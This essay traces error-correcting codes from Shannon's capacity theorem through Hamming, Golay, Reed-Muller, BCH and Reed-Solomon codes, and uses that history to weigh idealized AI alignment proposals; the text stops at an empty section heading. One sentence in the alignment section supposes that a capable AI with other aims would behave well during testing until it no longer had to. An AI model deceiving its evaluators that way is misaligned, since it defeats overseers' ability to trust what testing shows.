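# From Shannon's Theorem to Practical Codes, and What the History Suggests for Idealized Alignment Proposals

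## What a code is and what an idealized alignment proposal is

An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can recover the message even after noise has altered some of the symbols. The mathematician Claude Shannon founded the theory of such codes at Bell Laboratories in 1948, when he proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a transmission rate below which errors can be made arbitrarily rare. His proof did not include a code that engineers could use, and practical codes that came close to the limit arrived only in the 1990s.

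An idealized alignment proposal is a precise procedure for an AI system that nobody can run as stated, because it is uncomputable or would need an impossible amount of computation. Research on making AI systems pursue what people intend has produced or borrowed several of these since 2000. Similarly, coding theorists in 1948 could say exactly what an ideal system would do but had no machine that could do it.

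### Sending bits through noise

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described the basic problem as reproducing at one place a message chosen at another. The channel is whatever carries the message, such as a telephone line, a radio link to a spacecraft, or a disk drive, which carries a file from one time to another and may corrupt it in between. The simplest mathematical model is the binary symmetric channel, which carries 0s and 1s and flips each bit independently with probability p, whether it is a 0 or a 1.

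MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) considers a disk drive that flips each bit with probability p = 0.1, which makes it useless. Someone who reads and writes a gigabyte a day for ten years and expects never to see an error needs a bit error probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Better components would reduce the errors but cost more. The alternative is to keep the same drive and add computation before writing and after reading.

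The encoder turns a block of k message bits into a longer string of n bits, the codeword, which is sent through the channel. Since there are 2^k possible messages, there are 2^k codewords. The number n is the block length, and the ratio k/n is the code rate, so a code of rate 1/2 sends two bits for each message bit. The channel may flip some of the n bits, and the decoder estimates the original message from the bits it receives.

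A three-fold repetition code is a small example, with k = 1 and n = 3. The encoder sends 000 for a 0 and 111 for a 1. Suppose the channel flips each bit independently with probability 0.1, and 010 comes out. If the codeword was 000, the channel flipped only the middle bit, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. If it was 111, the channel flipped the first and last bits, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. When 0s and 1s are equally common in the message, 000 is nine times as likely to have been sent, so the decoder outputs 0. Choosing the codeword most likely to have produced the received bits is called optimal, or maximum-likelihood, decoding, and for this code it amounts to a majority vote.

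The vote is wrong when the channel flips two or three of the three bits. Exactly two flips have probability 3p²(1 − p), and three have probability p³. At p = 0.1 the sum is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028. The code lowers the error probability from 0.1 to 0.028, but it also lowers the rate from 1 to 1/3.

That is a poor tradeoff, and adding copies makes it worse. Five copies bring the error down to about 0.0086 at rate 1/5, and MacKay puts the number of copies needed for 10⁻¹⁵ at about sixty, so making one good disk drive would take sixty bad ones. The error probability per bit can also make a code look better than it is when messages are long. With three copies of everything, a decoded 1,000-bit message contains 28 wrong bits on average, and the chance that all of it arrives intact is less than one in a trillion. Coding theorists therefore also quote the block error probability, the chance that a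 decoded block contains any error.

Repetition suggests that driving the errors toward zero means driving the rate toward zero too, and according to MacKay this belief was widespread before 1948. Shannon proved it false. The capacity C of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per use of the channel, at which a suitable code can make the error probability as small as one likes. For the binary symmetric channel

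C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

H(p) measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit has flipped. At p = 0.1 it is about 0.47, which leaves a capacity of about 0.53. A rate of 1/2 is below capacity, so two bad drives could in principle match the reliability of sixty, or reach an error probability of 10⁻²⁴, if the blocks are long enough. No code with a rate above capacity can make the error probability arbitrarily small, however long its blocks. A proof that no method can beat a stated limit is called a converse.

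Codes that are "long enough" take too much computation to decode by direct search. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, a history of the field by two of its participants, point out that a direct search for the best codeword takes on the order of 2^k computations, where k is the number of message bits. That is two computations for the repetition code, but for blocks of 1,000 message bits it is a number with 302 digits.

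The usual model for radio and telephone links is the Gaussian channel. The transmitter sends a number, say +a for a 1 and −a for a 0, and the channel adds random noise drawn from a bell curve, so the receiver gets a number rather than a clean 0 or 1. A reading well above zero is strong evidence for a 1, while a reading just above zero is very weak evidence. A decoder that uses soft decisions keeps this information about reliability, while one that uses hard decisions loses it by first rounding every reading to 0 or 1.

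On this channel, the designer can improve reliability by raising signal power relative to noise power. The ratio of the two is the signal-to-noise ratio. By Shannon's limit, this ratio must exceed 2^η − 1 to reliably send η bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Real codes need a higher ratio, and the excess is called the gap to capacity. Engineers state the gap in decibels (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the power used to the power at the limit. A gap of 3 dB means using about twice the necessary power, 1 dB about 26 percent more than necessary, and 0.1 dB a little over 2 percent more.

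Costello and Forney calculate the gap for a system with no code. At η = 2 the limit is a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. Plain binary transmission at that rate needs a ratio of about 18 to keep bit errors down to one in 100,000, which is six times the limit, or a gap of about 7.8 dB. A designer with unlimited bandwidth could hope to gain another 3.35 dB. Hard decisions alone generally lose 2 to 3 dB, a large share of the possible gain.

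### What it means for an AI system to be aligned

No definition of alignment comes with a number comparable to a code's error probability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, gives as a common definition the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Much current research therefore uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

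In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defines alignment by motive rather than conduct, so an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Similarly, a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but misunderstands the request is still aligned, and learning more about the employer would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. This definition is attractive because it separates wanting the right thing from being good at it, but the line is hard to draw. For example, a system might infer its user's goals from the user's behaviour, start from a false assumption about how people make choices, and end up pursuing something the user would hate. It is not obvious whether that system is trying to do what the user wants and failing, or trying to do something else.

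Another question is what the system should be aligned to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses a list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily conflict, since a system can follow an instruction exactly and still damage the interests of the person who gave it.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three ideals that the word "alignment" covers. Task reliability means a system competently does what its developers and users ask. Social judiciousness means a deployed system does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance means a highly capable system does not optimize the world toward ends that people would reject. Work on one ideal can set back another. For example, a model that makes fewer false statements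 is more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may see mainly a more competent system, which is more dangerous if its aims are wrong.

Idealized proposals come mostly from the takeover-avoidance tradition. They are typically attempts to find a procedure that would make a system pursue what its designers or users intend, even though it can outthink its overseers. In that setting, intended behavior during testing is weak evidence, because a capable system with other aims would have a reason to behave well until it no longer had to.

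### Three ways to have an ideal and no machine

In its weakest sense, "solved in theory" means that an existence proof shows some object has the desired property but gives no usable way to find it. Shannon's theorem is an example. He showed that codebooks drawn at random do well on average, so at least one must do well. MIT News illustrates the search problem with four-bit messages and eight-bit codewords. Each of the 16 messages can have any of 256 strings as its codeword, so even this small code has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible codebooks. For thousand-bit messages, a single codebook would not fit on all the hard drives in the world.

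An uncomputable specification defines the right answer exactly, but no program can calculate it. Often the calculation would require knowing whether each possible program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in general. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is uncomputable because it weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. It is an ideal of capability, not alignment, since it maximizes a reward signal whether or not that signal reflects what anyone intended. Faster computers can't make an uncomputable definition runnable, but for some uncomputable quantities they allow ever better approximations, though without any way to tell how close an approximation is.

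A brute-force procedure is an ordinary program that takes absurdly long to run on large problems. Exhaustive decoding is the example from coding, and unlike an uncomputable specification, it works on small cases. One code that Costello and Forney analyse has six message bits and so 64 codewords, which any computer can compare in an instant. An engineer can test a faster decoder against the exact answer wherever exhaustive decoding is feasible. Nobody can test against an uncomputable specification this way without first replacing it with something weaker.

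In coding, the existence proof also gives a brute-force procedure, because there are finitely many codebooks of a given size and a program could in principle try them all and keep the best. Kun writes in an introduction to coding theory that after Shannon the problem became one "of complexity, not computability". The same may not be true of alignment. A search through all possible AI systems helps only if the searcher has a test that recognizes an aligned system, and a proof that such a system exists need not supply that test.

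The most important distinction here is between what alignment researchers call unbounded and bounded solutions. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power or, in a looser usage, a machine that could compute the uncomputable. A bounded solution runs on computers that people can build. A brute-force procedure can be an unbounded solution, and so can an uncomputable specification in the looser usage. A bare existence proof is not an unbounded solution because it contains no program.

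The standard illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game, because a chess move, unlike a step in arithmetic, does not follow necessarily from the one before. Poe had no unbounded solution. Shannon published one in 1950, which was to search the whole tree of legal continuations. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using ideas that were not part of the exhaustive search. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. Deep Blue did not play perfect chess, so it met a lower standard than the unbounded solution, but the lower standard was the one people cared about.

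To count as an unbounded solution, a proposal must be definite enough to write down as a program. "Play the move with the greatest ideal goodness" fails because nobody has said how to compute ideal goodness, and assigning it a symbol does not define it. "Do what humanity would want on reflection" also fails unless someone supplies a procedure for finding out what that is. By this test, there is no agreed unbounded solution to alignment as a whole. Researchers have unbounded treatments of parts of the problem, often with further simplifications that have nothing to do with computing power. One common simplification, which would be false even with an infinitely fast computer, is that an agent's reasoning takes place outside the world it acts on, where nothing in that world can damage or alter it.

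The history of coding covers the whole path from ideal to practice. Shannon published his theorem in 1948, and according to Costello and Forney, approaching the limit in practice was the field's central objective for the next half century. Alignment research has only the beginning of such a record. When people know an ideal procedure but cannot run it, what has it taken to reach a practical one, and how much can we learn about one case from another that is well documented?

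## 1948: Shannon proves that good codes exist without building one

Shannon's 1948 paper includes the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. To find how much information the line delivers, Shannon subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message, which he called the equivocation. Here it is 81 bits per second, so the line delivers 919. This is less than the 990 digits that arrive intact each second, because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. Counting correct digits would also credit a line whose output is coin flips with 500 bits per second, because half of the digits would match by luck.

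For a binary symmetric channel that carries equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the equivocation is H(p) bits per digit, where p is the probability that a digit is flipped. H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so flipping 11 percent of the digits reduces the capacity from 1 bit per digit to about 1/2.

### The theorem and the random-coding argument

Shannon proved his theorem for a broad class of channels. Moitra (2022), in *Error Correction and Shannon's Noisy Coding Theorem*, gives the version for the binary symmetric channel. As the block length n grows, the lowest worst-message error probability that any code of rate R can achieve goes to 0 if R is below 1 − H(p) and to 1 if R is above it. At p = 0.11, where 1 − H(p) is about 0.5, sufficiently long codes of rate 0.49 can make this error probability as small as desired, while even the best long codes of rate 0.51 almost always fail on their worst message.

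Shannon proved the positive half without choosing a particular code. He calculated the average performance of all codes, which is much easier to find than the performance of any one of them. Checking a particular code requires knowing how its codewords lie relative to one another, and with so many codewords that is infeasible unless the code has a lot of structure.

With n = 1,000 and a rate of 0.4, each message has 400 bits, so the code needs 2^400 codewords. If p = 0.11, this rate is comfortably below capacity. A fair coin flip determines each bit of every codeword, and the sender and receiver both get the finished list, called the codebook.

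The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The channel flips 110 bits per block on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the received string is almost always at a distance between 80 and 140 from the codeword the sender chose. The decoder looks for codewords within this range of distances from the received string. If there is exactly one, it outputs the corresponding message, and otherwise it gives up. Optimal decoding would do at least as well on average, but this cruder rule is easier to analyse.

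The decoder fails if the channel flips fewer than 80 or more than 140 bits, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. It also fails if a wrong codeword lies in the plausible range, between 80 and 140 flips from the received string. Each wrong codeword came from its own coin flips, so it is unrelated to the received string and typically differs from it in about 500 places. Only about 2^580 of the 2^1000 strings of this length are in the plausible range, so a given wrong codeword has a chance of about 2^−420 of being one of them. There are about 2^400 wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them is in the range is at most about 2^−20, or one in a million.

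For long blocks the plausible range can be very narrow as a fraction of n, and it then contains about 2^(nH(p)) strings. The chance of a false match is at most about

2^(nR) × 2^(nH(p)) / 2^n = 2^(−n(C − R)), where C = 1 − H(p).

If the rate R is below the capacity C, the probability that any wrong codeword in a randomly chosen code matches the received block shrinks exponentially as the blocks get longer. At capacity, the number of wrong codewords grows just fast enough to offset the shrinking probability that each one matches.

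The overall failure probability of about 0.2 percent is an average over all messages and all the codebooks that the coin flips could have produced. Some of these codebooks are terrible, such as the one in which every codeword is the same. But the codebooks cannot all fail more often than the average, so at least one fails no more than about 0.2 percent of the time.

A code that is good on average might still garble certain messages almost every time. To rule this out, Moitra starts with twice as many codewords as the code needs and throws away the half with the highest failure probabilities. No remaining codeword can fail more than twice as often as the average. If one did, every discarded codeword would fail at least that often, and the average would be higher than it is. Halving the list shortens each message by only one bit.

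The same arithmetic shows why the blocks must be long. At a rate of 1/2 and n = 1,000, about 2^80 wrong codewords would look plausible for each received string, so the decoder would always give up. This happens because the range from 80 to 140 is wide compared with 1,000. The width grows only with the square root of the block length, so at n = 100,000 the corresponding range is about 10,700 to 11,300, or 10.7 to 11.3 percent of the block. The argument then works at a rate of 0.49. Rates closer to capacity require even longer blocks.

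### Why no code can do better

A counting argument explains the converse. At p = 0.11 and n = 1,000, the channel turns a codeword into one of roughly 2^500 likely strings. To decode reliably, the receiver must assign most of those strings to that codeword, and it cannot assign the same string to two codewords. There are only 2^1000 strings, so there is room for about 2^500 codewords, which is a rate of 1/2. At a rate of 0.6 there would be 2^600 codewords, and a typical received string would be a likely result of about 2^100 of them, so the receiver could not reliably tell which one was sent. Moitra offers this as the intuition behind the converse, since a full proof needs exact definitions of "likely" and "most".

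Tolerating more errors does not raise the limit. Shannon showed that as blocks get longer, the highest achievable rate approaches the same number whether the designer accepts one failed block in a million or one in two. For short blocks, a stricter standard does lower the maximum rate.

### What the ideal system would cost

*Capacity-achieving codes via Forney concatenation*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, distinguishes the computation needed to construct a code, encode with it and decode it. Shannon's random code requires a lot of computation for all three.

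With n = 1,000 and a rate of 1/2, the codebook has 2^500 codewords, or about 3 × 10^150. The sender has to look up each message's codeword in the full list, because the codewords were chosen by coin flips and no short rule generates them. A receiver that checked 10^18 codewords a second would need about 10^125 years to decode one block. Even after that search, decoding 1,000-bit blocks would often fail at p = 0.11, because a rate of 1/2 is so close to capacity.

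Searching for the best codebook is far harder. Each of the 2^500 codewords could be any of 2^1000 strings, so there are 2^(1000 × 2^500) possible codebooks. This number is doubly exponential, meaning its exponent grows exponentially with the block length. Written out, it would have about 10^153 digits.

Longer blocks reduce errors but make direct search slower. At any fixed rate below capacity, the error probability of the best code falls exponentially with block length, so each added bit divides it by a roughly constant factor. With direct search, each added bit also multiplies the decoding work by a constant factor. As the rate approaches capacity, an added bit reduces the error probability less but multiplies the work by as much as before. Direct search is therefore least practical for codes with rates near capacity, which are the ones Shannon's theorem made attractive.

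Shannon described his argument as "not a pure existence proof" but conceded that it had some of the same deficiencies, and that using it to build a code was "generally impractical". Apart from trivial cases and certain limiting situations, he knew of no explicit sequence of codes that approached the ideal.

### What the proof gave engineers anyway

The most obvious gain was that a designer could now calculate the capacity of a channel, compare it with the rate of an existing system, and see how much room for improvement was left. The converse mattered here as much as the positive result, because without it, capacity would have been only the highest rate anyone had proved achievable, and a better method might have exceeded it.

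The proof also gave a reason to use long blocks. Shannon explained that a delay lets a large sample of the noise act on the signal before the receiver judges what the message was. The number of flipped digits varies a great deal relative to its average in a block of ten, but it is nearly predictable in a block of 100,000. A code that spans the whole block can exploit this predictability, which repeating each digit separately fails to do.

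The proof also implies that good codes are common. In the example above, the average failure probability is 0.2 percent, so at most one codebook in ten can have a failure probability above 2 percent. Shannon concluded that for long blocks, almost all codes are arbitrarily close to the ideal. A designer could therefore generate a codebook by flipping coins instead of doing the doubly exponential search.

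In 1948, it was easy in principle to obtain a good code, but nobody could obtain one with a short description and a fast decoder. Both require structure, which a random codebook does not have. Shannon suspected that the lack of explicit constructions was no accident, and he connected it to the difficulty of writing a rule whose output closely imitates a random sequence. Peter Elias later proved that some structure is harmless, since codes built from parity equations are on average as good as completely random ones. These codes don't need a giant table, but the decoder still has to search through the codewords.

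Shannon's paper contains one explicit code that reaches capacity, though only on a channel he called "somewhat unrealistic". In each block of seven digits, the noise on this channel flips either one digit or none. All eight possibilities are equally likely, so identifying which one occurred takes three bits, and the capacity is 4/7 bits per digit. The code has four message digits and three check digits, and the decoder uses the check digits to find and correct any flipped digit, so it makes no errors on this channel. On the binary symmetric channel with p = 0.11, about 17.5 percent of seven-digit blocks contain two or more flips, and the decoder gets all of those wrong. Shannon credited the method to Richard Hamming, a colleague at Bell Laboratories.

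### Did the theorem speed up practical codes?

If a theory of the ideal case made working codes arrive sooner, that would be a reason to expect something similar from idealized alignment proposals. In an online forum discussion that began in December 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that Shannon's theory helped designers of codes by showing them what was possible. He compared this to Joseph Black's theory of latent heat, which in his account helped James Watt see where steam engines were wasting energy. But Wentworth did not consider codes Shannon's main contribution. He thought the larger surprise was that every channel has a single capacity and every source a single information rate, so engineers did not need different hardware for different kinds of signal.

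Wentworth's main evidence was Hamming's code. People had sent messages over noisy lines for about a century without finding anything so efficient. Then Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, found the first efficient code within a few years of Shannon's theory. Wentworth also argued that the need for such codes was older than computers. Users of the early transatlantic telegraph often had to send messages several times, so a few minutes of coding by hand might have been worthwhile.

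Critics in the same discussion replied that the need was quite new. A telegraph clerk can usually correct one wrong letter in an English sentence from context, but context does not help with encrypted text or numbers inside a machine. Once thousands of engineers were working with digital computers, one of them would have found a similar code by trial and error, since four message digits allow only sixteen messages. One critic added that a slightly worse code would have made little difference. Sending four digits twice, with a parity digit on each copy, takes ten digits instead of seven, and falling hardware costs would soon have made up for the difference. That argument is stronger for computer memory than for an ocean cable, where extra capacity was expensive.

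The dates count against Wentworth's example. Hamming's code appears in the same paper that announced Shannon's theorem, so Hamming cannot have found it by reading the published theory. Thompson, in *The Origin of Error-Correcting Codes*, traces the subject to Hamming's encounter with a Bell relay computer in 1947, the year before Shannon published. Shannon may still have influenced Hamming, since the two were colleagues and could have discussed Shannon's ideas, but the order of publication is no evidence that he did.

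Hamming's account also favours the critics. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) traces the study to large computing machines, in which one undetected failure could ruin everything that followed. Two relay computers Bell Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds had 8,900 relays between them, and two or three failed each day. The machines could detect these failures, but they ran unattended on nights and weekends, so a detected failure often halted a computation. Hamming presented error correction as the next step after error detection, for which he said codes were already numerous, citing a code for radio telegraphy and the word count at the end of a telegram. He wrote that the need for correction had become important only recently. He was at least using the new theory's vocabulary by 1950, since the paper includes the phrase "effective channel capacity",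 but he did not measure his codes against Shannon's limit.

Wentworth said he would change his mind if shown an earlier or simultaneous discovery of a reasonably efficient error-correcting code by someone who did not know information theory. One case nearly qualifies. In 1949 the Swiss mathematician Marcel Golay published a code that uses three symbols instead of two and corrects any two errors in a block of eleven. *At the dawn of the theory of codes* (1993), a historical study, describes how the same code had appeared two years earlier as a system for betting on football pools. According to the Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of codes, Juhani Virtakallio constructed the system and published it in the Finnish pools magazine *Veikkaaja*. Each of eleven matches has three possible results, and the system's 729 bets always include one with at least nine results right. Virtakallio had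 no interest in noisy channels, so he did not discover an error-correcting code in the full sense, but his system shows that someone without the theory could find one of the most remarkable codes in the field while solving a different problem.

On short codes, the critics have the better argument, and codes like Hamming's would probably have appeared within a few years without Shannon. That is harder to claim for codes near capacity. Hamming asked how few check digits would suffice to correct one error per block, and he proved that his codes used the minimum. That question gave no reason to expect that a code with 1,000-digit blocks and a rate of 0.4 could be decoded reliably despite about 110 errors per block, or that almost any code would do if someone could decode it. Costello and Forney see Shannon's random-coding approach as the more direct inspiration for one later line of work, which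 began with Elias's convolutional codes and eventually led to the codes that approached the limit. This is better evidence of Shannon's influence than Hamming's code is, but it doesn't show how long the same ideas would have taken without him. In the first two decades, however, most coding theorists followed Hamming and looked for codes guaranteed to correct as many errors as possible.

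## 1949 to 1971: Algebraic codes and the pursuit of minimum distance

Coding theorists who wanted guaranteed error correction got it by building codes with algebraic structure, which also allowed fast decoding. Their work led to the codes used on the Voyager spacecraft and on compact discs, but not to codes that came close to capacity.

### Correcting one error

Hamming's seven-digit code has message digits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check digits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The sender sets the check digits so that each of these three groups contains an even number of 1s:

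- Check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Check 3: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Hamming used the message 1100 as an example. The message digits in the first group are 1, 1 and 0, which already contain an even number of 1s, so position 1 gets a 0. The other two groups each have the message digits 1, 0 and 0, so positions 2 and 4 each get a 1. The codeword is 0111100.

Suppose noise changes the fifth digit, and 0111000 arrives. The first group now holds 0, 1, 0, 0, which has an odd number of 1s, so check 1 fails. The second group holds 1, 1, 0, 0 and passes. The third holds 1, 0, 0, 0 and fails. Listing the results from check 3 down to check 1, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, gives 101, which is binary for 5, so the receiver flips the fifth digit and recovers the codeword.

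This works because Hamming assigned positions to groups by their binary numbers. Position 5 is 101 in binary, so it belongs to groups 1 and 3 but not to group 2. If there is an error, the check results form the binary number of its position, and 000 means there was no error.

With two errors, the decoder adds a third. If digits 5 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, but check 3 passes because the two errors cancel. The result is 011, or 3, so the decoder flips digit 3, which was correct, and outputs the message 0010.

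Hamming explained the limit in terms of minimum distance, the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. This code has a minimum distance of 3, so a string with one error differs from the right codeword in one position and from every other codeword in at least two. In general, a code with minimum distance d can always correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. A designer can also choose to correct fewer errors in order to detect more. With a minimum distance of 5, a decoder can correct two errors, or correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect up to four.

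*Coding Theory* (Dougherty, 2025), a history of how this engineering problem became pure mathematics, compares designing a code to placing floating ping-pong balls in a room. The aim is to fit in as many as possible while keeping them far apart. Adding codewords raises the rate, while spacing them farther apart lets the code correct more errors. For codes built from parity equations, Dougherty calls this tradeoff the field's "fundamental question".

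### Codes that correct many errors

Golay's 1949 paper included a binary code with 12 message bits in a block of 23 and a minimum distance of 7, enough to correct three errors. Each codeword has 2,048 strings within three flips of it: the codeword itself, 23 strings with one flip, 253 with two and 1,771 with three. There are 4,096 codewords, and 4,096 × 2,048 is exactly the number of 23-bit strings. Every 23-bit string is therefore within three flips of exactly one codeword, and mathematicians call such a code perfect. The only nontrivial perfect codes of the parity-equation type are the Hamming codes and Golay's two codes, as Costello and Forney note, so designers could not get longer codes by continuing the pattern.

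The Reed-Muller codes, which David Muller introduced in 1954, offered many more combinations of length, rate and distance. Irving Reed soon found a way to decode them by majority vote. The code with six message bits and 32 transmitted bits shows how this works. Label the 32 positions with the five-bit numbers x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the digit at each position is

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ + a₅x₅,

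where a₀ to a₅ are the message bits. If two positions have labels that differ only in x₁, their digits add up to a₁. There are 16 such pairs, so the receiver gets 16 separate estimates of a₁ and takes the majority. Seven errors can spoil at most seven of these estimates. The same method gives a₂ to a₅, and after subtracting their contributions the receiver finds a₀ by a vote over all 32 positions. The code has a minimum distance of 16, so seven errors is also the most that any decoder can guarantee to correct.

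In 1957, Eugene Prange introduced cyclic codes in technical reports for the US Air Force. In these codes, moving the last digit of any codeword to the front gives another codeword, so simple circuits can encode them and mathematicians can study them as polynomials. Three independent papers in 1959 and 1960 introduced two closely related families, the BCH codes, named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, and the Reed-Solomon codes.

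A BCH code of length 2^m − 1 can correct t errors with at most mt check bits. At length 1,023, m is 10, so 500 check bits guarantee the correction of any 50 errors, or about 4.9 percent of the block. At length 1,048,575, each error may require 20 check bits, so using half the block for check bits guarantees the correction of errors in only 2.5 percent of it. The codes can do somewhat better than this formula, but at a fixed rate the fraction of errors they are guaranteed to correct still falls toward zero as the blocks get longer. Reed-Muller codes have the same weakness, although mathematicians proved much later that these codes reach capacity with optimal decoding.

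Reed-Solomon codes work on symbols, typically bytes, rather than single bits. Suppose a message consists of two numbers, which define a straight line, and the sender transmits the line's height at six points. If noise alters two of the heights, the other four still lie on the original line. Any other line crosses the original at most once, so it can match at most three of the received heights, one correct and two altered. The receiver can therefore identify the original line with certainty.

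A longer message defines a curve instead of a line. With k message symbols, the curve is a polynomial of degree less than k, and two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than k − 1 points. If the sender transmits n values of the polynomial, any two codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 places, and no code with the same n and k has a larger minimum distance. The arithmetic uses a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. If the field has 256 elements, every result fits in one byte. The coding theorist Robert McEliece says in *The Ubiquitous Reed-Solomon Codes* that Reed and Solomon "hit the jackpot".

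### Replacing the search with equations

The algebraic structure also greatly reduced the computation needed for decoding. For BCH and Reed-Solomon codes, the receiver first calculates d − 1 check values, which are all zero if the received block is a codeword. Otherwise they depend only on the errors, and the receiver uses them to find a polynomial whose roots give the positions of the errors. In a binary code it then flips the bits at those positions, while in a Reed-Solomon code it has to calculate the correct symbols.

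The hardest step is finding the polynomial. By 1960, Wesley Peterson had reduced this to solving a set of linear equations, which takes a number of steps that grows roughly as d³. The equations have a repetitive pattern, and in 1968 Elwyn Berlekamp published a method that uses it to reduce the growth to roughly d². One Reed-Solomon code, later used on Voyager, has 223 message bytes, 32 check bytes and a minimum distance d of 33. Direct search would have to compare about 10⁵³⁷ codewords, while d³ is about 36,000 and d² about 1,100. Each step takes several operations, but an ordinary circuit can still easily perform them all.

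In *History of Long Block Codes*, Berlekamp recalls that methods for constructing codes came first, and decoding algorithms, implementations and applications followed. For Reed-Solomon codes, Berlekamp's algorithm came eight years after the original paper, and the launch of Voyager came nine years after that.

### Why larger distances did not lead to capacity

These fast decoders correct errors only up to half the minimum distance, which is the right limit for a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors. Shannon's theorem is about random noise, though, and allows the decoder to fail on some patterns as long as they are rare.

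The random code from 1948 shows how different the two standards are. With 400 message bits and blocks of 1,000, it fails only about 0.2 percent of the time on a channel that flips an average of 110 bits per block. But among its roughly 2⁷⁹⁹ pairs of codewords, the closest pair probably differs in only about 32 positions, so its minimum distance guarantees the correction of just 15 errors. Someone who ranked codes by minimum distance would reject this one, although it usually corrects about seven times as many errors as its minimum distance guarantees.

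Random codes built from parity equations have larger minimum distances. In such a code, the minimum distance equals the smallest number of 1s in any codeword other than the all-zero one. At rate 1/2, the expected number of codewords in which at most a fraction δ of the digits are 1s is about

2^(n/2) × 2^(nH(δ)) / 2^n = 2^(n(H(δ) − 1/2)).

For long blocks this is close to zero until H(δ) reaches 1/2, at δ ≈ 0.11. The typical minimum distance is therefore about 11 percent of the block length, and a decoder that stops at half the distance can correct about 5.5 percent errors. Shannon's limit for rate 1/2 is about 11 percent, because the capacity 1 − H(p) equals 1/2 at the same value, so stopping at half the distance halves the noise the code can tolerate. A channel that flips 5.5 percent of its bits has a capacity of about 0.69, so using it at rate 1/2 leaves more than a quarter of that capacity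 unused.

Codes can survive more errors than this because random errors rarely concentrate in the positions where the sent codeword differs from another. Suppose two codewords differ in 110 of 1,000 positions. The wrong one will look at least as likely as the right one only if the channel flips at least 55 of those 110 digits. A channel that flips 10 percent of all digits will flip about 11 of them on average.

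Codes with larger minimum distances were hard to find. Random codes achieve a distance known as the Gilbert-Varshamov bound, which Costello and Forney describe as the best known general guarantee for block codes. Later algebraic codes beat it, but only with alphabets of at least 49 symbols. Even keeping both the rate and the relative distance above zero as the blocks grew was a "Holy Grail" for the algebraists of the 1960s, according to Costello and Forney, although typical random codes do it easily.

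Minimum distance is a better guide when errors are already rare. On a Gaussian channel, most decoding failures of a moderately sized code then produce a nearest neighbor of the transmitted codeword. The factor by which the code reduces the required power approaches its minimum distance times its rate. A repetition code gains nothing by this measure, because its rate falls as fast as its distance grows. For the 32-bit Reed-Muller code, the factor is 16 × 6/32 = 3, or about 4.8 dB. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, its real gain with soft decisions is only about 3.8 dB, because each codeword has 62 nearest neighbors.

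The algebraic decoders also performed worse because they used hard decisions. Their equations needed every received digit to be a definite element of the finite field, so the receiver rounded each reading before decoding. Suppose a code requires an even number of 1s among four bits, and the readings are +1.2, −0.9, −0.1 and −1.1, where positive readings stand for 1s. Rounding gives 1000, which breaks the rule but doesn't show which digit is wrong. A receiver that kept the readings would flip the third digit, which is by far the least reliable because its reading is closest to zero, giving 1010. This method, known as Wagner decoding, is optimal for such a code and takes hardly any computation. Researchers found ways to add some reliability information to the algebraic decoders, but these fell short of optimal decoding. Rounding loses 2 to 3 dB on the Gaussian channel, so a transmitter needs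 roughly 60 to 100 percent more power to compensate.

Costello and Forney compared the gains of three short codes under optimal hard-decision decoding. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, a 31-bit Hamming code reduces the energy needed per message bit by 0.9 dB, a 31-bit Reed-Muller code by 1.6 dB and Golay's 23-bit code by 2.3 dB. A rate-1/2 code at the Shannon limit would reduce it by about 9.6 dB. Costello and Forney attribute the small gains to the short blocks and to hard decisions, which account for roughly 2 dB of the shortfall.

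Minimum distance was still attractive because mathematicians could often prove a lower bound on it with algebra, whereas they usually could not calculate how often a long code would fail near capacity. Most textbooks of the period covered only the algebraic theory. But coding theorists could at least use capacity to measure how much they lost by pursuing a substitute goal. Alignment researchers who adopt a substitute goal have no figure comparable to capacity, so a similar shortfall could be harder to notice.

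### Reed-Solomon codes in use

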